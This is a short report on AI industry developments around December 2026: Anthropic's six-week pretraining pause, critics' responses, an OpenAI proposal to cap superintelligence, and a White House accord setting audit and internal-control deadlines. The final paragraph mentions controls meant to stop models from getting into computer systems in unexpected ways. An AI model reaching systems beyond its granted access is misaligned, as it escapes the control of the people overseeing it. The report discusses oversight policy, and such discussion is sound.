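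On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that kept training would gain by a factor of about 1.3, a real but hardly decisive advantage. Amodei also asked for a federal law with compulsory testing, outside audits and the power to block dangerous releases.

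Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders could not check the delay because only Anthropic knew the original date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected more fundamentally to Amodei's assumption that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate, so racing to set a good example still speeds up the race.

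Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would help with almost everything in the staged approach, since people have a much better chance of checking a machine only slightly smarter than they are. It would require an agreed way to measure that difference and a means of stopping any company that exceeded the limit.

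The firmest dates so far come from an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the date would not be breaking the law.
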